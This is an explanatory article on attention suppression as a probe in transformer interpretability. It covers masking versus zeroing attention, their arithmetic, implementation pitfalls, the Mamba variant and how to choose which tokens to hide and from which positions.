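# Suppressing attention to chosen token types at selected layers as a probing method

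## What hiding tokens from attention can show

Attention suppression is a method for finding out what a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes from particular parts of its input. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention weighs the tokens received so far and draws information from them. The researcher picks a class of tokens and some of the layers, blocks those layers' attention to those tokens, and compares the output with the model's normal output. If the output changes, those layers were probably drawing on the hidden tokens.

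In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the tokens of the question "What is the most popular sport in Japan?" (expected answer "Baseball") into three classes. The punctuation class contains the question mark and the special marker that opens the sequence. The content words are "most", "popular", "sport" and "Japan", and the function words are "what", "is", "the" and "in". One can then ask, for instance, whether the model needs to attend to the content words in its middle layers to form its answer.

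### How information moves in a transformer

A transformer first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own. A layer makes two additions to it, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network, which is a small neural network that transforms a vector without looking at any other. Writing x(i) for the stream at position i, a(i) for the attention output and m(i) for the feed-forward output, a layer computes

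new x(i) = old x(i) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head derives three shorter vectors from every stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. Roughly, the query expresses what a position is looking for, the key what a position has on offer, and the value what it will hand over. To decide how much position i should take from position j, the head multiplies query and key into a score, the attention logit:

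s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The head adds up the values in these proportions, w(i, 1) v(1) + … + w(i, i) v(i), multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position i. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, writes the weighted sum for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

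The sums stop at i because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. In the example, the position of "sport" can attend to "popular" but not to "Japan". Vaswani and colleagues enforce this rule, called causal masking, by setting the logits of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those positions get no weight. Complete suppression, or attention knockout, does the same to tokens that the model could ordinarily attend to.

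In a standard transformer, attention is the only route between positions. The feed-forward network and layer normalisation, a rescaling step, treat each position separately, and the residual stream only carries forward what each position held in earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can use only the present token, because nothing brings information from the others. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, based their attention knockout on this fact, reasoning that if information from one position is critical to the output at another, some attention layer must have transferred it.

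Suppose the prompt about Japan ends at the question mark. The vector at that position starts out representing a question mark and has to end up predicting "Baseball". The association between Japan and baseball may well be stored in the model's parameters, but the information that this question is about Japan can reach the last position only through attention. Blocking attention from that position to "Japan" therefore tests whether the model relies on getting this information directly from the "Japan" token.

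A knockout tests only one of several routes, however. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, attention in the early layers copies a question's content into the tokens after it. When the answer position is blocked from reading the question, these tokens can still read it, and the answer position can still read them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* therefore treats its knockout as a measure of what the answer position's direct reading adds to whatever leaks through these tokens, not of the model's total access to the question. The last position may also have read "Japan" before the blocked layers, and its own residual stream can then carry the information through them.

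### The experiment in four steps

The basic procedure is short.

1. Choose the tokens to hide, and the reading position, that is, the position from which to hide them. In the example these might be the four content words and the last position of the prompt.
2. Choose the layers. Researchers usually take a run of consecutive ones, a layer window, such as layers 5 to 16 of a model with 32.
3. Run the model again on the same prompt, lowering the attention logits from the reading position to the hidden tokens in those layers. The softmax shares out the freed weight among the tokens that remain visible.
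4. Compare the result with the unaltered run. The answer may change, or the model may give the same answer with a lower probability.

When Wu and colleagues hid punctuation in the early layers and content words in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo".

Tokens can also be grouped by their role in the prompt rather than by grammar. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides a prompt containing a grid puzzle into system instructions, worked demonstrations and the description of the test grid. It blocks attention from the final position to one region at a time across a window of five layers, without changing the prompt's text, and records the relative change in the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens. In one selected model, the answer depended strongly on the system instructions over a range of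 intermediate layers. The study treats this result only as a reason for larger experiments, partly because the effect depends on which region and window the experimenter selects.

### Why looking at attention weights was not enough

Reading a model's attention weights takes much less compute than hiding tokens, because the model calculates the weights anyway. A large weight from the last position to "Japan" could indicate that "Japan" matters. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and for some years researchers widely used heat maps of attention weights as explanations.

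In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the practice of using attention weights to explain predictions. They worked mostly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held reliably. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative review, the model attended heavily to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace built a different set of weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction barely changed. Shuffling that review's weights at random moved the output by a median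 of 0.006.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used nearly the same four steps as above. They took trained text classifiers, set chosen attention weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and compared the decision with the original. With their main type of model, across four datasets, removing the item with the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the great majority of cases, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Part of the reason may be repetition, since a question about sport often signals its topic in more than one sentence. The weights were still somewhat informative. When they compared removing the top-weighted item with removing a random one, and only one of the removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the top-weighted item. But ranking items by gradient often found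 a smaller set whose removal changed the decision than ranking them by attention weight did.

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. A model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights searched for separately for each review do not belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not refute the first, since attention might offer one of several explanations. Some of the test tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, forcing uniform weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. When they gave learned weights to a simpler network without access to context, it performed better than with uniform weights, so the learned weights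 did encode something about which words mattered. They did, however, find the weak correlations reported by Jain and Wallace convincing.

Much of the dispute was about what an explanation has to do. A heat map can look sensible to a person (plausibility) without showing what the model's output depends on (faithfulness), and only faithfulness is at issue here. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that attention patterns are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening. I have nothing to add to that for recurrent networks, but transformers make the problem worse in a specific way.

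Each transformer layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so by the upper layers each vector already contains information from many tokens. A large attention weight on the position of "Japan" therefore no longer means a large weight on the word itself.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights match each input word's influence in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and correlated those changes with the attention weights. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and slightly negative in the third. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a number theory model. The input at the prime 31 has the largest causal effect but receives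 almost no attention. The input at the prime 11 is one of the two most attended, but its effect is not in the top ten.

### Deleting words, removing heads and tracing states

Three other interventions resemble attention suppression, and it is easy to read the results of one as if they came from another.

The most obvious way to test whether "Japan" matters in the prompt "What is the most popular sport in Japan?" is to delete it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, which estimates the deleted token's importance from the drop in the answer's probability. This shows whether the word matters to the output, but not where in the network it matters, because deletion removes it from every layer and every later position at once. It also leaves the model with a different and rather odd question,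 "What is the most popular sport in?". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises the related objection that changing the input vectors changes the queries and keys computed from them, and therefore the whole attention pattern. Suppressing attention to "Japan" leaves the word in the prompt, and positions outside the intervention can still attend to it as before.

Removing an attention head disables it for every token. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this to a translation model by replacing the output of one head at a time with zeros. Removal made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads that process the source sentence, and in half of those cases quality improved. The experiment measures how much the model depends on a given head when all the others still work.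 It reveals little about which words matter, since several heads may attend to "Japan" and removing any one of them may have no noticeable effect. Suppression usually hides "Japan" from all the heads in a layer instead, while still letting them attend to the other tokens.

Causal tracing works by restoring information. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". The first run is normal, and they save the model's internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. The third repeats the second, but they put back the saved state at one position and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried enough information to help restore the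 answer. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

For the question about Japan, causal tracing would test which states hold the information the model needs to answer "Baseball", while suppression would test in which layers the last position receives it. Geva and colleagues describe this as the difference between where information is located and where it propagates. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes removing a component, which tests whether the behaviour suffers without it, from restoring one, which tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back at least partly.

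Information can be decoded from a state even if the model does not rely on it there. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained on sequences of nested brackets, where nesting depth can be decoded from the residual stream. Erasing the directions that encode this depth had little effect on the models' accuracy, but blocking the single attention connection to the bracket that currently needs closing made accuracy over long distances collapse. Interventions on the queries and keys showed that the erased directions do help determine where attention goes.

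## Removing attention to a token: the operation and its arithmetic

A researcher can remove a token from a head's attention either before or after the softmax. Both methods give the removed token a weight of zero, but they affect the other tokens differently, which can change the result of an experiment.

**Masking**, or attention knockout, sets the hidden token's attention logit to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weights of the remaining tokens grow. Geva and colleagues do this for every head in the layer by adding the hidden token to the mask that already blocks later tokens. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) did the same to whole classes of image patches. For example, in pictures where a model confused ceiling with sky, they hid all the patches labelled "sky" from every image patch in every layer.

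**Zeroing** sets the hidden token's attention weight to zero after the softmax. The head's other weights don't change, so they now sum to less than one. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this operation attention lobotomy and uses it to study how the language model Qwen3-8B copies a name from its prompt.

Zeroing attention weights and then renormalising gives exactly the same weights as masking, as *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) and *Mask2Cause* (2026) both point out. Serrano and Smith, who set weights to zero and rescaled the rest, were therefore masking. The important difference between methods is whether the remaining weights again sum to one. A method's name does not reliably show this, so it is safer to check the equation or the code. For example, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues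 (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, describe Geva and colleagues' method as zeroing the attention weights, although the original equation puts minus infinity before the softmax.

### How much the head's output changes

Suppose a head gives the hidden token a weight w, and that token's value vector is v. The head's normal output o is the weighted sum of all the values, including the term wv. Zeroing deletes that term and does nothing else:

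change under zeroing = −wv

Masking also rescales the rest. Let Z be the sum of exponentials by which the softmax divides. The hidden token accounts for a share w of it, so without that token the sum is (1 − w)Z. The other tokens' exponentials have not changed, so each of their weights grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w). The new output is

(o − wv) / (1 − w)

and subtracting the old output o gives

change under masking = w(o − v) / (1 − w)

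Go and Park (2026) prove this formula step by step in *PeekKV*, and Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier proof in *CAOTE*. Both groups wanted to save memory by discarding the stored tokens whose loss would change a model's output least.

Let r be the average value of the remaining tokens, weighted in their original proportions. Then o = wv + (1 − w)r, and the change under masking simplifies to w(r − v). Masking thus replaces the hidden token's contribution, wv, with wr, while zeroing replaces it with zero, so the two results differ by wr.

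Suppose that, at the last position of "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", one head divides all its attention among four tokens. The marker that opens the sequence gets 0.70, "Japan" 0.15, "sport" 0.10 and "popular" 0.05. Real values are long vectors, but this example uses one invented number for each token, in the same order: 0, 6, 4 and 2. The head's normal output is the sum of these values weighted by attention, 0 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.40.

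| Hidden token | Weight | Value | Factor on the other weights (masking) | Output after masking | Output after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.70 | 0 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 1.40 |
| "Japan" | 0.15 | 6 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| "sport" | 0.10 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| "popular" | 0.05 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.30 |

Masking "popular" multiplies the other weights by only 1.05. Masking the opening marker multiplies them by 3.33, so "Japan" goes from 0.15 to 0.50 and the output more than triples, even though the marker contributed nothing to it. Zeroing the marker leaves the output unchanged. First tokens often have a large weight and a small value, as the marker does here, for reasons covered in the discussion of attention sinks.

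The choice of operation matters even for tokens with small weights. The other weights then grow very little, but the removal's other effects are also small, so the relative difference between masking and zeroing can still be large. For "popular", masking lowers the output by 0.03, while zeroing lowers it by 0.10, about three times as much.

Experiments usually hide a whole class of tokens at once. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, extend the masking formula to this case. If the hidden tokens have weights w1, w2 and so on, with a total of W, then

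change under masking = [w1(o − v1) + w2(o − v2) + …] / (1 − W)

The effects of masking tokens one at a time do not add up to the effect of masking them together, because the attention weights share a denominator. In the example, masking the marker raises the output by 3.27 and masking "Japan" lowers it by 0.81, which suggests a rise of 2.45 for the pair, but masking both raises it by only 1.93. Under zeroing, the changes within a single head add up exactly.

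These formulas are exact for one head, in one layer, at one reading position. Changes in different heads can partly cancel, so, as Go and Park note, the sum of their sizes is only an upper limit on the change in the stream. Experiments are needed to find out how the change affects later layers.

### What each operation confounds

If a model's answer gets worse after masking, the model may have needed the hidden token, or the extra attention to other tokens may have done the damage. For this reason, He and colleagues zero the attention weight after the softmax. The weights of all the other tokens stay the same at that operation, so misplaced attention to them cannot explain a failure. They also argue that simply switching attention to a prompt token on or off cannot show whether the token helps by supplying information or by influencing how strongly later positions attend to some other token.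 They therefore cut single connections, such as the one from a context word to the name, and leave every token's own state available to the rest of the model.

I think the first argument holds only for the layer where the cut is made. Later layers compute their attention from the altered residual stream, so their weights can change too. He and colleagues saw this in two of their five prompt templates, where cutting the context words' attention to the name also sharply reduced the answer position's attention to it in late layers.

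When a token is masked, each remaining token gains weight in proportion to what it already had, so the largest gain goes to the token that already had the most. In one example, *VisiPruner* (2025) removed image tokens that attracted a lot of attention but had small values, though it removed them from the whole model rather than from selected layers. The removed tokens had held 0.0534 of the attention weight, and 0.0505 of weight went to similar tokens in the system prompt. When such tokens absorb the freed weight and have values near zero, r is also near zero and masking behaves much like zeroing, but the two operations can give different results when a content word absorbs it.

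Zeroing has a different problem, which is that it leaves the attention weights summing to less than one. The model never encountered this during training, because softmax weights always sum to one. The hidden token may also have contributed a roughly constant amount that later layers rely on, whatever the input. Removing that amount can then disturb the output even if the token carried no information about the particular prompt.

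*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the operations in a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. The researchers masked the marker that opens the prompt or, in separate runs, set its value vector to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing its weight for every reading position. Over 15 starting situations, masking shifted the robot's planned actions by a median of 0.036 and value zeroing by 0.238. Replacing the marker's value with the one from another situation shifted the actions by only 0.003. The model evidently depended on a value being present, but hardly on which situation it came from. With zeroing alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the marker carried important information about the scene.

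Zheng and colleagues tested whether masking did less harm because the extra weight on the other tokens made up for the loss. With queries, keys and values held fixed, they measured the change in the attention layers' output, which averaged 5.67 under masking and 2.96 under value zeroing. Masking therefore disturbed the attention layers more but the final actions less, and they could not determine why. In full trials, the robot succeeded 107 times out of 250 without any edit, 116 times with masking (a difference that could be chance) and 140 times with value zeroing. These results come from a single trained model, but they are a good reason not to use the output formulas to predict behaviour.

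Both operations have side effects, so running both is an easy check if the compute budget allows. A result that appears under only one may be due more to the rescaling, or to the missing weight, than to the hidden tokens.

### Doing it in code

The change to an ordinary attention layer takes only a few lines:

```
s = q · k / √d + causal mask

if this layer is in the window and method is "masking":
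    s[all heads, reading positions, hidden tokens] = −infinity

w = softmax(s)            # over the tokens each position can read

if this layer is in the window and method is "zeroing":
    w[all heads, reading positions, hidden tokens] = 0

output = w · v
```

The token's logit has to be set to minus infinity rather than zero, because the exponential of zero is one, which still gives the token some weight. Most other mistakes come from differences between real software and this outline.

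Fused attention kernels are fast implementations that save memory by never building the full table w. They work through the keys in small blocks and keep only running totals. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues cut the working memory of one calculation from about 9 gigabytes to about 17 megabytes by not storing the table. Masking still works if the kernel accepts an arbitrary mask, but zeroing has no table to act on. Code that tries to edit the weights can run without an error and change nothing. The simplest remedy is to switch to a slower implementation that computes the weights explicitly.

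One can also keep the fast kernel. Many kernels can return L, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, for each reading position, and Zhang and colleagues use it to recompute any single weight w from its logit s as exp(s − L). Given w, v and the normal output o, the formulas above give the output after zeroing, o − wv, or after masking, (o − wv)/(1 − w), without the table of weights.

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one. An intervention that covers only the last position of the prompt stops working after the first generated token, because the next position can attend to the hidden token. For longer answers, the code has to repeat the intervention at every step. The row numbers also change, since with a cache the attention table often has just one row, for the newest token.

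Deleting the hidden token from the cache is a different experiment from masking attention to it. Deletion hides the token from every later position, but positions processed before the deletion have already attended to it and may pass on its content. Reusing a cache from an unaltered run causes a similar problem, because its states were computed without the intervention.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 of these sets, so four heads share each set. Changing a key or value, or deleting a cache entry, therefore affects all four heads. To hide a token from only one head, the code has to change that head's attention logits or weights. This distinction matters less when the token is hidden from every head, but the mask still has to cover 32 heads rather than 8.

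If every key is masked for a position, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns NaN (not a number), which spreads through the rest of the calculation. Go and Park point out that this cannot happen when the masked token comes earlier than the position, since a position always gives some weight to itself. It can happen if the position is also blocked from attending to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so masking it for all positions leaves it with no unmasked keys.

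Some programs use a very large negative number in place of minus infinity. This avoids the error but can be worse, because if every logit in a row has the same value, however low, the softmax gives all the tokens equal weight, including the hidden ones and even later tokens that the model should never attend to. It is better to exempt such rows from the intervention, or to set the head's output there to zero and report this.

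Rows where the hidden token held almost all of the weight also need care. If it held 0.9999, masking multiplies the other weights by 10,000, along with their rounding errors. Go and Park prevent the divisor 1 − w from falling below one millionth. Zheng and colleagues left out reading positions where any head gave the opening marker more than 0.9999 of its attention. This kept 97.2% of positions overall but only about half in the layer where attention to the marker was strongest, so the average for that layer comes from a selected group of positions.

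Three quick checks catch most of these errors. With no tokens hidden, the model should produce its normal output. With tokens hidden, their weights should be exactly zero in the chosen layers, and the remaining weights should sum to one under masking but not under zeroing.

### Hiding tokens in Mamba, which has no softmax

Mamba is a family of language models that pass information along the text without softmax attention. Each layer keeps a running state, a summary of what it has processed so far, and updates it at every token. In simplified form, with u(t) as the input at position t and y(t) as the output,

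state(t) = A(t) · state(t − 1) + B(t) · u(t)

y(t) = C(t) · state(t)

The model computes A, B and C from the tokens. A controls how much of the old state remains, B controls what enters the state, and C controls what the current position reads from it.

There are no attention weights to remove here, but one can work out how much each earlier token contributes. Writing out the updates one after another gives y(i) as a sum over all positions j up to i, in which the input u(j) has the coefficient

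M(i, j) = C(i) · A(i) · A(i − 1) · … · A(j + 1) · B(j)

This coefficient acts as an attention weight, and setting it to zero hides token j from position i. The other coefficients stay the same, so the operation corresponds to zeroing rather than masking. The resulting total is not abnormal, however, because the coefficients are not required to sum to one.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to subtract a hidden token's contribution and found that the model could often still access information from that token. The information leaks through an earlier step in each layer, a convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, so the three positions after the hidden token already contain some of its information when they enter the running state. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, which makes it hard to calculate how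 much to subtract from those positions.

Sharma and colleagues settled for a blunter intervention, replacing the hidden token's input to the convolution at the chosen layers with an average taken over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This hides the token from all later positions, not just the last one. In tests on 700 facts, blocking the words that express the relation (such as "professionally played") in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had its strongest effects in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48. Because the intervention also affects every position between the hidden token and the last one, they did not draw strong conclusions about what the last position reads directly.

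Endy and colleagues went back to cutting the single connection, setting M(i, j) to zero in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. For Mamba-2 they first had to rewrite the layer, because the original fast code doesn't calculate these coefficients. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly, and hid groups of tokens from the last position over nine consecutive layers. Hiding the subject in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer in every model, as it does in GPT-2. They take this as evidence that the simple cut works after all, but it does not remove the leakage that Sharma and colleagues described. A large drop is still informative, since it occurs despite any leakage, but a small drop could mean that the information got through via a neighbouring token.

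The architectures also differed in which layers depended on the relation words, mainly the earliest layers in GPT-2 and the later ones in the Mamba models. Hiding the first token had a marked effect in GPT-2 but not in Mamba. Endy and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that attention sinks are more pronounced in models whose attention weights must sum to one. A simpler contribution may come from the use of two different operations. For GPT-2 they used Geva and colleagues' code, which masks, so hiding a first token with a large weight greatly increases all the other weights. For Mamba they used zeroing, which leaves the other weights unchanged. Repeating the GPT-2 runs with zeroing would show how much of the difference is due to the choice of operation.

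Endy and colleagues also used a property that softmax attention does not have. Each Mamba layer has many separate channels, and the size of A determines how quickly information in each one decays. Cutting the connection from the subject to the last position in only the third of the channels with the slowest decay had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in the third with the fastest decay had little or no effect. This fits the idea that the slow channels carry facts across the text and the fast ones mostly process the current token and its immediate neighbours.

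When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position of Mamba-1 from reading itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly one, whatever it had been before. They call this surprising and leave explaining it to future work. Losing information seems unlikely, on its own, to make a model almost certain of the right answer, so the cut may be changing the final calculation in some other way.

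## Choosing which tokens to hide and from which positions

A knockout requires two lists: the tokens to hide and the reading positions to hide them from. Papers usually define the first list carefully but sometimes leave readers to work out the second. Both matter because a model may depend on attending to a word from one position but not from another.

### Ways to define a token class

Grammatical classes are the easiest to build because software can assign them. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) ran the part-of-speech tagger from spaCy, a language-processing library, and sorted its tags into four groups. They used the groups to measure attention, but the same groups would also work for suppressing it.

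| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Special tokens and punctuation | the model's special tokens, punctuation marks |
| Content words | nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs |
| Function words | determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, auxiliary verbs, pronouns |
| Others | numbers, symbols, spaces, interjections, words the tagger cannot classify |

Any such scheme has borderline cases. The tagger treats "not" as a particle, which makes it a function word here even though it reverses the meaning of a sentence. Numbers fall into the last group, so hiding the content words of an arithmetic problem would leave every number visible.

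Geva and colleagues instead sort tokens by their role in the question. Tokens that name the subject form one class, and all others count as relation tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation tokens are "is owned by". In a longer question, the relation class would also include articles and punctuation, so an effect of hiding this class might not come from the words that state the relation.

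Answer labels are another natural class of tokens in few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the real question. If each example is a film review followed by "Positive" or "Negative", those two words are the labels.

For longer texts, single words are often too small a unit to hide. *Thought Anchors* (2025) hides whole sentences of a model's written reasoning. Dalton (2026) applied the same method to addition problems in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, but found that sentences didn't work well as units because models also write headings, bullet points and short phrases. Dalton therefore treated each heading, each bullet point and each sentence within a paragraph as a separate unit.

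Chat models also receive tokens that the user never typed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, which adds special tokens that separate messages and mark who is speaking. These tokens can be treated as a separate class. The template also affects which token is in the last position. In *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), the last token of a Qwen3 prompt is a line break from the template rather than the user's last word. In models that accept several kinds of input, tokens can also be grouped by input type, such as image patches.

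### From words to tokens

Taggers and datasets mark words rather than tokens, so researchers usually record where each word starts and ends in the prompt, get the same positions for each token from the tokenizer, and put every token that overlaps a chosen word into the class. The number of words doesn't reliably predict the number of tokens. In the prompts that He and colleagues used, the Qwen3-8B-Base tokenizer splits each of the names "Emily Dickinson" and "Beyoncé" into two tokens.

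When a name spans several tokens, the last one usually matters most. Geva and colleagues give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". They hid all but one of the name's tokens from the last position of the prompt. When the visible token was the last one, GPT-2 usually predicted the answer as well as before. When it was the first or second-to-last token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. Because of causal masking, only the last of the name's tokens can attend to the whole name. A researcher who hid just the first token of each name might wrongly conclude that the model did not need the name.

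For answer labels, the opposite may be true. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) taught models invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" through examples in the prompt. They report that when a label has two tokens, the first carries the information about which kind of sentence the label followed. A likely reason is that the model has to produce the first token before the second, so it needs to find the first. It is safest to hide all the tokens of a word first, then test them separately.

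A token can also span two classes, for example when the tokenizer joins a full stop to a closing quotation mark. *Lend Me Your Eyes* tokenizes the template, the text and the instruction separately so that no token crosses the text's boundaries. This can change the tokens the model would normally receive, so the unaltered run should use the same tokenization.

The first token of the prompt is a special case because hiding it tends to have a large effect, whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues hid the subject from the last position, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%, but it fell by at most 40% when they left the first token visible, even if that token belonged to the subject.

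Differences in class size make it hard to compare classes by their total attention. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, which generates pictures from a written prompt followed by five tokens from a chat template. The template tokens received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text when prompts averaged 7.9 tokens, but only 29% when prompts averaged 82 tokens. Their share fell because the prompts were about ten times as long. In both cases, an average template token received six to seven times as much attention as an average prompt token.

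The same problem affects suppression, since hiding 80 tokens removes more input than hiding five. A study should therefore report the size of each class and, where possible, compare the effect of hiding it with that of hiding the same number of random tokens.

### Hiding tokens from the last position or from others

Geva and colleagues hide tokens from the last position only. Hiding them from every later position also stops the tokens in between from relaying the hidden tokens' content to the last position. If this mask covers every layer, it has the same effect as deleting the hidden tokens without renumbering the rest, because no information can leave the hidden tokens' positions.

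Dalton hides units of reasoning that the model has already written. The later text stays the same, so it may still repeat something the model originally took from the hidden unit.

One can also choose reading positions in the middle of the prompt. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) stopped the answer labels in few-shot prompts from attending to any earlier text. This changed the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five layers or to random non-label words. The paper concluded that the labels collect information about their examples in the early layers, and that the last position reads it from them later.

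Gao and Gao later found a similar arrangement in three newer models, but at a different depth. They copied internal states between pairs of prompts that differed in one example sentence. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the effect of that sentence passed mostly through the label tokens' states in layers 7 to 20, and hardly at all through their states in the first seven layers. A comparison of the first five layers with the last five would miss most of this effect. The models and tasks differ, so both results may be right, but a knockout that uses labels as reading positions should cover the middle layers too.

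*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) lists, for every attention cut, the reading positions, the tokens hidden from them, and the question the cut is meant to answer. The paper studies Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses between several options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model calculates the option's score. To make names and descriptions conflict, the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. On 320 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time.

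Hiding each option's name from its marker in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. Hiding the name from the description's tokens, even in all 28 layers, left it at 71.6%. So the names strongly influence the choice through the markers, and a researcher who hid them only from the descriptions would have missed this. The colon between name and description could belong to either, and Khan and colleagues counted it as part of the name.

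In the same study, accuracy stayed at 90.3% when the text was hidden from the markers in all 28 layers and the names were in their normal places, although the text made up 38.5% of the tokens. The model needs the text to answer questions about it, so the content presumably reaches the markers through other tokens, or through two later attention layers that the knockout did not cover. A marker's own name and description made up only 2.5% of the tokens, but hiding the name alone changed about half of the choices.

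Li and colleagues masked attention from the same positions, the template tokens, and varied which tokens they hid. They ran a fast version of Qwen-Image for a single step on prompts such as "An apple". When the template tokens could not attend to the prompt, the apple remained largely intact. When they could not attend to the image tokens, the apple disappeared once the mask covered the first two layers. They infer that the prompt's meaning passes to the image tokens in the first layer and from there to the template tokens in the second. Later layers then depend on the template tokens for information about the object.

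Some of these tests don't reveal a clear path for the information. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) investigates why filler tokens, which add no content, can help Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers. Preventing the last stretch of filler from attending to the worked examples, or to everything before it, changed accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. Another mask hid that stretch only from the answer tokens. The paper concludes that the benefit is spread across the sequence rather than coming through one dominant connection.

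### While the model reads the prompt or while it writes

A language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, then generates new tokens one at a time. *IntroLM* (2026) calls these stages prefilling and decoding. A researcher can hide tokens in either stage or both.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), which edits internal states rather than attention, distinguishes between edits applied to both the prompt and the generated text, to the prompt only, and to the last position of the prompt only. Editing the prompt's states can still influence everything the model writes afterwards, because generation uses those stored states.

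Suppose a mask stops every token after "Japan" from attending to it while the model processes "What is the most popular sport in Japan?". The keys and values stored for those later tokens then lack information from "Japan", and every generated token uses these keys and values. But generated tokens can still attend to "Japan" itself unless the mask stays on during generation.

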